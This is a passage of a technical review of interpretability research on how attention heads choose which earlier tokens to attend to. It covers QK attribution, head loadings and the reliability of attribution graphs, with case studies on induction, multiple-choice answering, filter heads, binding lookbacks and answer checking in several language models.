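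Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead used training to find the pairs that matter. They pointed out that ordinary SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the queries and keys, also learn to preserve differences that don't affect attention. For example, a token with a very low score gets almost no weight, whether its score is −8 or −12. They trained separate dictionaries for queries and keys, mainly to reproduce the attention *pattern*. Then they trained a mask that could switch off individual pairs of features in individual heads, with a penalty for each pair left on.

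For a layer of GPT-2 small with 12 heads and 2,400 features in each dictionary, there are about 69 million possible entries. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000, and the reconstructed attention patterns remained close to the originals. This is good evidence that most possible pairs don't matter, at least in the three layers tested. Some of the surviving pairs were still hard to interpret. One query-side feature was active on a large share of tokens and could not be understood from its examples alone, but one of its strongest key-side partners was active only on the start token. The query-side feature seems to make heads attend to the sink, so a model may control its sinks partly through features and not only through constant biases.

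Wynroe and Sharkey had to start with the full table of pairs before shrinking it, and they worried that this would take too much computation for larger models. Other researchers trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers. Kamath and colleagues note that this work included an analysis of how features that one head writes interact with key-side features in a later head. Kamath and colleagues mainly added a systematic way to find which heads to examine.

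### Which heads carried the connection?

A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and most of their attention scores have nothing to do with the output a researcher wants to explain. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading for each edge in the graph. Take a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ one layer later, with SAE directions $d_s$ and $d_t$. The loading of head $h$ is

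$$L_h = f_s\, f_t\, (d_t^T\, W_{OV}^{(h)}\, d_s)\, A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

The expression in brackets measures how well the head's OV circuit converts the source direction into the target direction. Adding the loadings of all heads in the layer gives the part of the edge due to attention. The MLP and the residual stream supply the rest.

Suppose both features have an activation of 1. One head puts 0.9 of its attention on position $j$ and has an OV match of 2, so its loading is 1.8. Another puts 0.1 of its attention there and has an OV match of 5, so its loading is 0.5. The first head accounts for 78% of the connection, so we would divide its attention score among feature pairs first.

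The second head shows a weakness of this procedure. It gets a low loading because it attended elsewhere, but it could have carried much more than the first head if it had attended to the same token. If a feature pulled its attention away, that feature may be important to the explanation, but the head's low loading gives us little reason to examine it.

Sometimes only a few heads have high loadings. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studied a model that had been trained further to make its attention sparse, using a prompt that asked for the opposite of "large". Five query-key pairs in late layers accounted for 80% of the total connection strength between the "large" features and the output "small". The features behind those queries and keys were consistent with what Kamath and colleagues had found for antonyms.

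### Why the method needs an SAE at every layer

Head loadings are hard to calculate in the original attribution graphs because an edge between two transcoder features can span many layers. In each layer, the information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads. With 12 heads per layer and 10 layers between the features, this gives $13^{10}$ combinations, or about 138 billion. The number grows exponentially with the number of layers, and it is even larger if we count the intermediate tokens at which a path can stop. Cross-layer transcoders don't solve the problem.

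Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer, which they call checkpointing, so that each edge covers only one layer and can pass through at most one head. In this 10-layer example, each edge has 12 possible heads. Longer paths remain in the graph as chains of edges with features in between.

Kamath and colleagues tried replacing each attention layer with a sparse, more interpretable version, and also tried training SAEs on the attention layers' outputs. With both methods, errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graph. They instead chose SAEs on the residual stream itself. These SAEs reconstruct the whole vector afresh at each layer.

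This choice gives up one of the main benefits of transcoders, the fixed weights that connect features at the same token. An edge between two residual-stream features now includes the layer's real, nonlinear MLP. The method uses a gradient to estimate what passes through the MLP, so that part of the edge may apply only to the prompt being analyzed.

Both versions still contain error terms. An error term has no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues could explain attention to the correct option using features that mark a correct answer. They couldn't fully explain how the model computed those features, because error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens. Ameisen and colleagues had a more extreme case, a request for malware written with scrambled capital letters, where almost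 every node in the graph on the scrambled words was an error.

### How far can one trust the graphs?

QK attribution uses an attribution graph to identify the relevant heads and features, so any problems with the graph also affect the attribution. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organizations published a joint review of the method, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on open models, but not yet the extension to attention. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for interpretability tools, has since added graphs that combine QK tracing with a sparse replacement for attention layers.

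The review describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. A more serious problem is that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen put it in their part of the review. This can happen because training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its geometry. For example, earlier research had found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task contain features that resemble entries in a lookup table. A list of feature pairs could have the same problem. If a head compares two positions along a curve, the list might show many separate matches between individual points.

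Ameisen and colleagues tested whether their graphs predict what happens in the real model. They removed features one at a time, and the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. When they made the same change in the rebuilt model and the original, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short chains in a graph therefore deserve more trust than long ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested replacements for MLPs that use only the most active of the model's own neurons, plus a simple linear correction. All of them changed the model's next-token predictions substantially less than transcoders did, which is another reason for caution.

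Removing a feature can also change which other features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token and set the rest to zero. Many features score just below the cutoff, so a small change can make them active and set others to zero. Across five pairs of SAEs in small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed the selection in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. Standard attribution graphs hold this selection fixed, and their median error on the main pair was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Choosing the top features again after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121.

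However, when Li put the corrected activations back into the model, they predicted its preference for the right verb form less accurately than the standard ones, with an average error of 0.285 compared with 0.146. The features that enter and leave the selection exaggerate the real change, and in the original model a change in the SAE's error cancels out the excess. The swapped features may therefore reflect the SAE's cutoff more than the model. The effect also depends on the type of SAE. For one that keeps every feature with a positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075.

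A second training run of the same SAE may produce a different graph. Li rewrote the features of one run as combinations of features from another, and could reproduce 85% of the first run's graph (by squared size) on the features active in that run. This fell to 47% when the second run's graph included only its own active features, and most of the drop came from features just below the cutoff. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each SAE feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the model's vectors and preserving its predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had little effect individually, but together they covered a similar set of directions in each run. For QK attribution, this suggests giving more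 weight to the combined contribution of related features than to a single pair with a very specific label.

Graphs also differ from prompt to prompt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs of how a model comes to represent a concept, using 100 prompts per concept. The graphs shared a core of features and varied outside it, although the core was less distinct for reasoning. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) similarly divides nodes in three open models into core nodes, which stay steady when the wording of a prompt changes, and variant nodes, which don't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits that look different can be interchangeable in what they do. It studied circuits made of model components and leaves open whether the same is true of circuits made of features. If it is, two graphs with different feature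 pairs could both be right.

### Cheaper attribution

Chen and colleagues propose a method that runs the model once and divides each attention score among the earlier *components* that wrote to the residual stream, such as heads and MLPs. It then works backwards from the output, passing credit through queries, keys and values until it reaches the input tokens. The method doesn't need gradients. It also doesn't require training an SAE for every layer or changing components one by one to see what happens, both of which take a lot of compute.

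They tested it on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Alice". In GPT-2 small, their best version gave the correct name more credit than any other token on 97 of 100 prompts. A version that followed only the keys did so on 21. The full version also recovered three connections between groups of heads that earlier researchers had established by intervention, including whether each connection ran through the query, key or value.

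The savings reduce detail, because the method can show that a head's output raised an attention score but not which features in that output were responsible. The number of paths also grows quickly with depth, so the method has to drop weak ones, and it credits some components with large effects simply because many paths run through them. Chen and colleagues tested it only on this task, whose circuit was already well understood.

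Approximations aren't always faster than interventions. For 48 changes at one token in a small Pythia model, using Li's corrected graph took 10.3 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, while recomputing the affected layer exactly took 2.93. Recomputing also gives the actual effect of a change, whereas Chen and colleagues' method describes only the computation on the original input.

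## Which features decide the earlier token a model copies from?

The Aunt Sally graph leaves two steps unexplained. First, the "Sally" token has to receive information that it follows "Aunt". Then the last "Aunt" has to attend to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues traced both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with head loadings and QK attribution.

### Finding Aunt Sally

In the first step, the "Sally" token attends back to the "Aunt" before it. Most of the many edges between these two tokens in the graph turn an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature. One group of heads carries nearly all the strong edges of this kind. These heads respond to features for first names on the query side and to features for titles that come before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. Researchers usually call heads like these previous-token heads, but here they seem to find the previous token at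 least partly by its content.

In the second step, the last "Aunt" attends to "Sally". A small set of heads turns the "Sally" features there into "say Sally" features, which make "Sally" likely as the next token. These heads attend more strongly to any name and, separately, to tokens with a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature.

To test the preference for aunts and uncles, Kamath and colleagues picked heads with high loadings and scaled that feature on the "Sally" token, only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. Removing the feature made the model stop copying "Sally" and predict common aunt names instead. "Sally" was still a name, so the general preference for names was evidently too weak to sustain the copying.

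They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. This fits their explanation, though they leave closer study for later. It also means that seeing no change after switching off a single head is poor evidence that the head didn't contribute to the output.

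This kind of copying is called induction. When a text contains A followed by B and A appears again, the model predicts B. In the strictest version, A is the same token both times. The Aunt Mary Sue prompt has a strict match, between "Mary" and "token after Mary", as well as the looser match on names of aunts. Because the two contributions add, a head could favour "Sue" over a name that follows some other Mary. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) had already found that some induction heads in GPT-2 small specialize in long matching prefixes and others in short ones. A head could specialize in long prefixes by adding up several matches, but Kamath and colleagues report no intervention on the Mary Sue prompt.

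### Matching by sound

A match can be much looser than the one between "Mary" and "token after Mary". *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining what an attention head does across many texts, and uses it to study induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely, a behavior called fuzzy induction. The paper reports heads that match words across languages, words with their opposites, the first item of one list with the first item of another, and "aunt" with "uncle".

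In one example from a passage of verse, a head attends strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hasn't appeared earlier, so a strict induction head would have nothing to match. The largest contribution to the attention score comes from pairing a query-side feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break by turning a "current token is a line break" feature into a "say a line break" feature. The OV circuit does the same thing as in literal induction, and the only difference is that the QK circuit matches similar sounds instead of identical tokens.

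This is a clear example of a head that selects a token using some features and copies different information from it, since neither sound feature represents a line break as something to predict. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from an attribution for one pair of tokens in one passage, and Luger and colleagues report no test in which they removed the sound features. "Gleam" and "dream" also share their last three letters, so a pair like "gleam" and "theme" would better test whether the head matches sounds rather than spelling.

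### Finding the right option

The third case in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The choices are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the prompt ends just before the letter of the answer. The model continues with "B". The original graph had the same gap as the Aunt Sally graph, with a direct edge from "B" features on the "B" token to the output "B".

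Before they could test it, Kamath and colleagues guessed that an early step copies the letter "B" onto the "1945" token, where a "correct answer" feature is also active. In this account, the last position attends to that token because of the feature and picks up the letter. Later heads then use the letter to attend to the "B" token itself.

QK attribution supported the central part of this, that the key-side features are "correct answer" features. They pair with query-side features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and with the query-side constant, which is present whatever the text. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more so when the model is about to choose an option.

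Kamath and colleagues steered "correct answer" features on the key side. In one test they reduced the features on option B, and in two others they also added them to option A or option C. They applied each change to all the tokens from the start of one option's content to the start of the next option's. When they moved the features to another option, the model's answer changed to that option.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, reports a test of this case on 129 two-option questions. The same model answered the ordinary version of every question correctly, and its answer-selecting heads attended more to the correct option. In one of these heads, pairs of "correct answer" and "need to answer" features raised the attention score far more than 1,000 randomly chosen pairs did on average. Luger and colleagues later found that multiple choice is only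 a small part of what a head of this kind does on ordinary text.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found related evidence in two open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, they used school science questions to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors. The probe learned to predict, from the vector at the line break after each option, whether the model would choose that option. When they applied it without retraining to questions about an object's colour, it picked the right option every time in the middle and late layers. These models therefore also seem to mark a correct option at its end, and to do so in a similar way for very different questions.

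Wong and colleagues also studied when the models settle on an answer, by shuffling the letters while keeping the options in the same order. Right after the last option, a probe could decode the chosen option's place in the list but not its letter. The letter became decodable only in late layers, near the point where the model has to answer. Interventions along the probes' directions supported this order. This differs somewhat from the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model chooses at the last token position by attending to the correct option. In the open models, information about the chosen option is already present at an earlier token position, so attention from the last position may sometimes retrieve a choice the model has already made.

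### What if the question comes after the options?

The LessWrong forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* objects that if the options come before the question, the model can't mark "1945" as correct when it processes it, because the question hasn't appeared yet, and it can't add the mark later. Yet some models do well on such prompts. On school science questions, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6% correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first.

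The post then compares which heads contribute most directly to the correct letter in each format. It tests three Llama 3 models, each on a different kind of question, and finds nearly the same heads in both formats. It concludes that these models can't be relying mainly on a "correct answer" feature in either format.

The first half of this argument seems right, but the second is weaker because a list of heads shows which heads carried the answer, not which features drew their attention. The same head could match a "correct answer" feature when the question comes first and something else when it comes last. The post allows for this possibility.

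Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found that some heads in the middle layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model pick out the list items that meet a condition. They call these filter heads. For example, when a prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and then asks for the fruit, these heads attend mainly to "Peach" at the last token.

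In their main experiment, Sharma and colleagues took the queries of these heads at the last token and inserted them into a run on another prompt, with a different list and a question about another category, such as vehicles. The new list also contained a fruit. If the query encodes "fruit", the heads should now attend to that fruit and the model should name it. This happened in 86% of cases. Changing a single head often had too little effect because other filter heads and backup heads counteracted the change, much as in the Aunt Sally experiment. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask to select a set of heads, which resulted in 79 heads, less than 2% of the total.

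The queries seem to encode the category rather than a particular answer. They still worked 80% of the time when taken from a list with no fruit. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" gave a query that found items of either kind in 65% of cases. Sharma and colleagues saved the queries before rotary position encoding, so the match depends little on where the item was in the original list.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the keys. After inserting the "fruit" query, they swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, leaving both values in place. Attention moved to the unrelated item, and the model named it in 78% of cases. This is direct evidence for routing, since the item matched neither question and the model named it only because it now had the fruit's key.

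The same heads worked almost as well for finding a person by profession (84%), less well for nationality (50%) and the country of a landmark (58%), and hardly at all for rhymes (4%). Models may still be able to match by sound, since Sharma and colleagues selected these heads on categories of objects, and the head that matched "gleam" with "dream" is in another model.

To test whether the model needs the filter heads, researchers forced these heads to attend only to the start token. Accuracy on prompts the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 22.5%, but only to 99.6% when they did the same to 79 random heads. Accuracy at counting the items in a category fell only to 89.8% (with a different set of 64 heads), so the model must count mostly in some other way.

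When the question came before the list, inserting the queries had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues suspected that, in this order, the model marks each item as a match or a non-match while reading it. They replaced the vectors at every item with vectors for the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy dropped to 46% with the question first, but stayed at 96% with the question last. They then planted the mark on a wrong item, using its vectors from a prompt where it was the correct answer, and removed the mark from the other items. The model chose the item with the planted mark.

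This kind of mark closely resembles the "correct answer" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was studied on a prompt that also puts the question first. So the LessWrong post is probably right that a "correct answer" feature isn't needed in general, and Kamath and colleagues are probably right that the feature directs attention on their prompt. A model can also use both methods together. Queries taken from question-first prompts still worked 40% of the time on question-last prompts, so the last position encodes the category to some extent even when the model relies mostly on the marks.

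### Which drink belongs to whom?

A category doesn't identify the token to copy if several items belong to it. Suppose a text says that Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. To answer a question about Carla's cup, the model has to link "coffee" to "Carla". Researchers call this binding.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied such stories in three open models, mainly Llama-3-70B. Their questions ask what a character *believes* a container holds, so the correct answer is "unknown" if the character never saw it filled. They found that the models retrieve the answer through a mechanism they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits on an earlier token alongside the payload, which is the content the model may need later. The other copy, the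 pointer, sits on the token that will retrieve the payload. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address, and when they match, its OV circuit copies the payload forward.

The reference information here is mostly about order. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, and these marks are called ordering IDs. Answering the question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks:

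1. The "coffee" token holds the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup as an address. The question supplies the same IDs as a pointer. The last token attends to "coffee" and brings back a payload, which is the information that the answer is the *second* drink.
2. That payload now serves as a pointer. The last token attends to the drink marked as second and brings back the word "coffee".

To test this, Prakash and colleagues paired the story with another in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so that the answer is "tea". They then copied the last token's vector from the run on this second story into the run on the original. If the vector contains the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contains only "first drink", the model should copy the first drink in the original story, "beer", which is wrong for both stories. When they copied the vector at any layer from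 34 to 52, the model output "beer". After layer 56, it output "tea". The answer therefore seems to reach the last token between layers 52 and 56.

A lookback resembles induction but needs an extra copying step. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the last token is a second "Aunt", so the model can form the right query from that token's content. The last token in these stories is a colon, so the model must first copy the reference to Carla and the cup there from the question.

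The clearest sign that the two copies must match comes from stories that add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which gives Bob knowledge of her cup. Prakash and colleagues took vectors from a run with this sentence and put them into a run where Bob couldn't see her. Replacing only the vectors at that sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing only those at later tokens worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, the change worked only when they replaced both. This is expected if the address is at the sentence and the pointer is at the later tokens, because replacing only one would leave them mismatched. They are less sure what this lookback carries, but suggest it is the ordering ID of the character being observed.

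Each of these experiments used 80 pairs of stories made from templates. Prakash and colleagues also found signs of the same process, at similar layers, in BigToM, a more natural set of stories, but they could repeat only some of the experiments there.

### What happens with twenty pairs?

With two characters, "first" and "second" are enough to tell everything apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked whether order still works in longer lists. They compared three ways a model might retrieve what it needs, and designed pairs of prompts on which each would give a different answer. For example:

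- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Counterfactual: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They ran the model on the counterfactual prompt, took the vector at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the run on the original prompt. If the vector encodes order (the positional mechanism), it points to the second pair, and the model should output "jam". If it encodes the word in the question (the lexical mechanism), it points to Ann, and the model should output "ale". If it encodes a direct pointer to the answer (the reflexive mechanism), the model should find "pie" in the original list and output it. If the vector makes no difference, the model should still output "tea".

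In lists of 20 groups, the models relied mainly on order only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the models relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, so the models still had information about order, but it was less precise. This pattern held for nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and two of them showed it on all ten tasks. It is consistent with the lookback results, since in a story with two characters every character is either first or last.

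A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer certain questions. In "Ann loves pie", the model processes "Ann" without access to the later token "pie", so the key at "Ann" can't contain information about pie. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model stores a pointer to "Ann" at the "pie" token. The "pie" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Ann".

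Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether this pointer is the answer itself by using a counterfactual answer that was missing from the original list, such as "cod". If the vector already contained the answer, copying it from the same layer as before should have made the model say "cod". It didn't, although copying the vector from one layer later did make the model say "cod".

They also blocked attention between particular tokens in Gemma 2 2B. For questions that need the reflexive mechanism, accuracy fell to 6% when the word in the question couldn't attend to its earlier occurrence or the token right after that in layers 8 to 12. For questions that can use the lexical mechanism, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the question word couldn't attend to any item in the list, because that mechanism needs only the question word itself.

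Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula for the logit of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{lex}\,[i = i_L] + w_{ref}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that order, the question word and the direct pointer select. Order contributes a bell curve, $\mathcal{N}$. Its width $\sigma$ and the lexical and reflexive weights all vary with position in the list. Each bracket is 1 for the selected group and 0 for all others. For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. Treating order as exact explains part of that low score, since the bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending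 on which word in the group the question asked for.

With 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the order-based mechanism almost stopped working for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### What the cases have in common

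| Case | Query side | Key side | Carried | What researchers changed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt Sally | the last "Aunt" | "name of an aunt or uncle" | "Sally" | one kind of feature, in the keys only | one prompt |
| Rhyme | "-ea" sound at line end | line break after an "ee" sound | line break | nothing | one passage |
| Multiple choice | about to answer; constant | "correct answer" | letter of the option | one kind of feature, on the key side | steering on one prompt, attention on 129 questions |
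| Filter heads | category in the question | category of the item | the item | whole queries and keys | about 500 prompts per test |
| Lookbacks | order of character and object | the same order, stored on the drink | order of the drink, then the drink | residual stream | 80 pairs of stories per test |
| Long lists | order, question word or pointer | matching information in the list | the paired word | residual stream | nine models, ten tasks |

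In most of these cases, the deciding feature on the earlier token records what came before the token, whether it answers a question, or which other word it goes with, rather than what the token is. An earlier layer has to write this information before a later head can match it, so a full explanation of the attention usually needs at least two steps. Filter heads are the main exception when the question comes last, because they match an item by its own meaning. The OV circuit mostly copies information from the attended token, although in a lookback it may first copy a pointer.

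The evidence that attention is responsible is most direct for Aunt Sally, multiple choice and filter heads, where researchers changed the keys and left the values alone. Prakash and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last token, which changes everything that later layers compute there. This shows what information the last token uses, but both groups had to infer from other tests that the information acts through queries. Neither group broke it down into individual features, though Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, have since looked for category and binding information directly in queries and keys.

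The cases with the most readable features are based on the fewest examples. In the Aunt Sally case, we don't know how the heads would behave if the text mentioned three aunts, or whether the same features would matter for "Doctor" or "Captain". Kamath and colleagues named the heads after what they do on this one prompt, and expect them to do other things on other prompts.

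## How does a shift of attention switch a later feature on or off?

In the cases so far, features make a head attend to the token the model copies. Features can also shift a head's attention away from a token, or determine which of several heads attends to it. Either change can switch a later feature on or off, even though the information at the earlier token stays the same.

### Turning away from the repeated name

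In the indirect object task, GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how the model does this, using whole attention heads rather than features. The model scored the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

A few late heads, called name movers, supply most of the answer. At the final "to", these heads attend to earlier names and copy whichever name they attend to. Their OV circuits would copy "John" just as readily as "Mary", so the answer depends on where the heads attend. On average, 0.59 of their attention went to the right name.

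"Mary" comes early in the text, before anything marks it as the answer, so its key probably contains little about the task. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for what shapes the name movers' queries. They used path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output from another text, but only along a chosen path. The other text had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. When they patched the paths from four heads in layers 7 and 8 to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

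These four are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. They attend from the final "to" mainly to the second "John" (0.51 on average) and write a signal at "to" that steers the name movers away from the first "John". This is an example of Q-composition. The signal could steer the name movers by lowering the score of "John" or by raising the score of "Mary".

One part of the signal identifies the repeated name, and the other identifies where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two using prompts in which one part pointed to the wrong name, and found that position mattered more. The position part comes from still earlier heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first one or to the token just after it. Giving these heads' outputs a false position did at least 88% as much damage as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the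 name but not its position did less than 8% as much damage.

If repetition turns the name movers away from "John", repeating "Mary" as well should cause the model to make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues added a sentence in which Mary had a good day, and the model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). They don't fully understand why the extra "Mary" works, since it also changes where the S-inhibition heads attend.

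Wang and colleagues' account is incomplete in other ways. Switching off all the name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because backup heads took over, as in the Aunt Sally experiment. The 26 heads in the circuit reproduced 87% of the original preference on their own. But when the researchers searched for combinations of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps as large as 87% of the original preference.

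### What does the position signal encode?

Wang and colleagues left open how the model represents position, which could be as a place in the text, a distance between the two names, or something else. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* investigated this with SAEs, removing features one at a time from the output of layer 5, and found three that mattered. All three seemed to be active on repeated names, and which ones were active depended on whether the name had first appeared before the word "and" or after it, as "John" does in "Mary and John".

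The researchers then tested this idea without SAEs. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the name with outputs from a very different prompt, which had new names, filler text at the start, and more filler between the two occurrences. Only the name's place relative to "and" stayed the same. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against a run with those outputs set to zero. When the other prompt differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%.

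So the absolute position of the name and the distance between its two occurrences hardly matter. The remaining 43% is harder to interpret. The same features may respond weakly to "alongside", or the model may also have a more general signal for the order of the names. For either signal to affect attention, the keys at "Mary" and "John" must differ in a way that the query can match. (Researchers have since looked for this signal in the singular vectors of the heads' weights, too.)

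### One banana, two sets of heads

In the indirect object task, the same heads can attend to either of two names. By contrast, in the yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana, two sets of heads can attend to the same word, and each set passes it on to a different feature.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question, as they had first expected. Tracing back from "Yes", they found "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things that was active only in the yellow version. Tracing back from "No", they found features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a "discordant statements" feature that was active only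 in the red version.

Both features got much of their input from the "banana" token, where the source features included some for bananas and some for nouns in general. These source features varied a little between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained why they led to plausibility in one case and discordance in the other.

The two cases differed in which heads carried the information. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance heads and discordance heads. Both attend from the colour word to "banana", but concordance heads do so more strongly when the word is "yellow", and discordance heads when it is "red".

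A made-up example shows how this could switch the later features on or off. It has one concordance head and one discordance head, and treats all the tokens other than "banana" as a single token with a score of 2 that carries nothing relevant. With "yellow", the concordance head scores "banana" at 4 and the discordance head scores it at 0. With "red", the scores swap. Each head would contribute 3 to its own later feature if it attended only to "banana", and each feature needs an input of 1 to activate.

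| Colour word | Concordance head's attention to "banana" | Input to "plausible properties" | Discordance head's attention to "banana" | Input to "discordant statements" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.88 | 2.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| red | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 2.64 |

The "banana" token and both OV circuits are the same in the two rows, but a different feature passes its threshold in each.

Kamath and colleagues tested the real heads on the yellow prompt. They changed only the query-side input to the concordance and discordance heads, adding one "red" feature and reducing one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Moderate changes to the features were enough. Because the edit didn't change the values, the result is strong evidence that attention controls the answer on this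 prompt. Scaling the output of even one of these heads could also flip the answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect.

Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing it from "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, and the model answers "Yes" only if all of them agree. A single clear mismatch could then be enough for a "No", just as a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without multiplying because the answer is far too large. But the discordance heads may simply have stronger outputs, and a difference in intervention size on one question can't rule that out.

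### Checking a sum without computing it

The same heads seem to check simple arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". From the "23" token, the concordance heads attend more to the second number when the sum is right, and the discordance heads attend more to that number when the sum is wrong.

The important query-side features represent numbers separated by 5. They raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores when "5" is on the key side, and do the opposite when "6" is. Kamath and colleagues again found no clear sign that the model first computes 23 or 24 and then compares. It seems to detect that 18 and 23 are part of a sequence that goes up in fives, so the second number should be 5.

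The weights of the heads fit this account. Across feature pairs, the concordance heads' QK circuits tend to have positive weights and the discordance heads' tend to have negative ones. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ show the same tendency, and one can compute them without any SAE. If a direction $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $W_{QK}\, v = \lambda v$, and having $v$ on both the query and the key side contributes

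$$v^T W_{QK}\, v = \lambda\, \|v\|^2$$

to the score, before scaling. A positive eigenvalue therefore rewards a match along that direction, and a negative one penalizes it. This shows a general tendency but doesn't explain the "yellow" and "banana" match specifically, which involves two different words. It would if the model represents yellowness in a similar direction at both tokens.

Research on other models also suggests that checking an answer is separate from computing it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four open models (roughly 1.5 to 4 billion parameters) short word problems in which the solution might read "5 + 8 = 13" and then conclude that Jane has 16 apples. In all four models, error detection relied heavily on what the paper calls consistency heads, which are in the lower and middle layers and check whether the written numbers match. The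 models computed sums mostly in higher layers, after the check.

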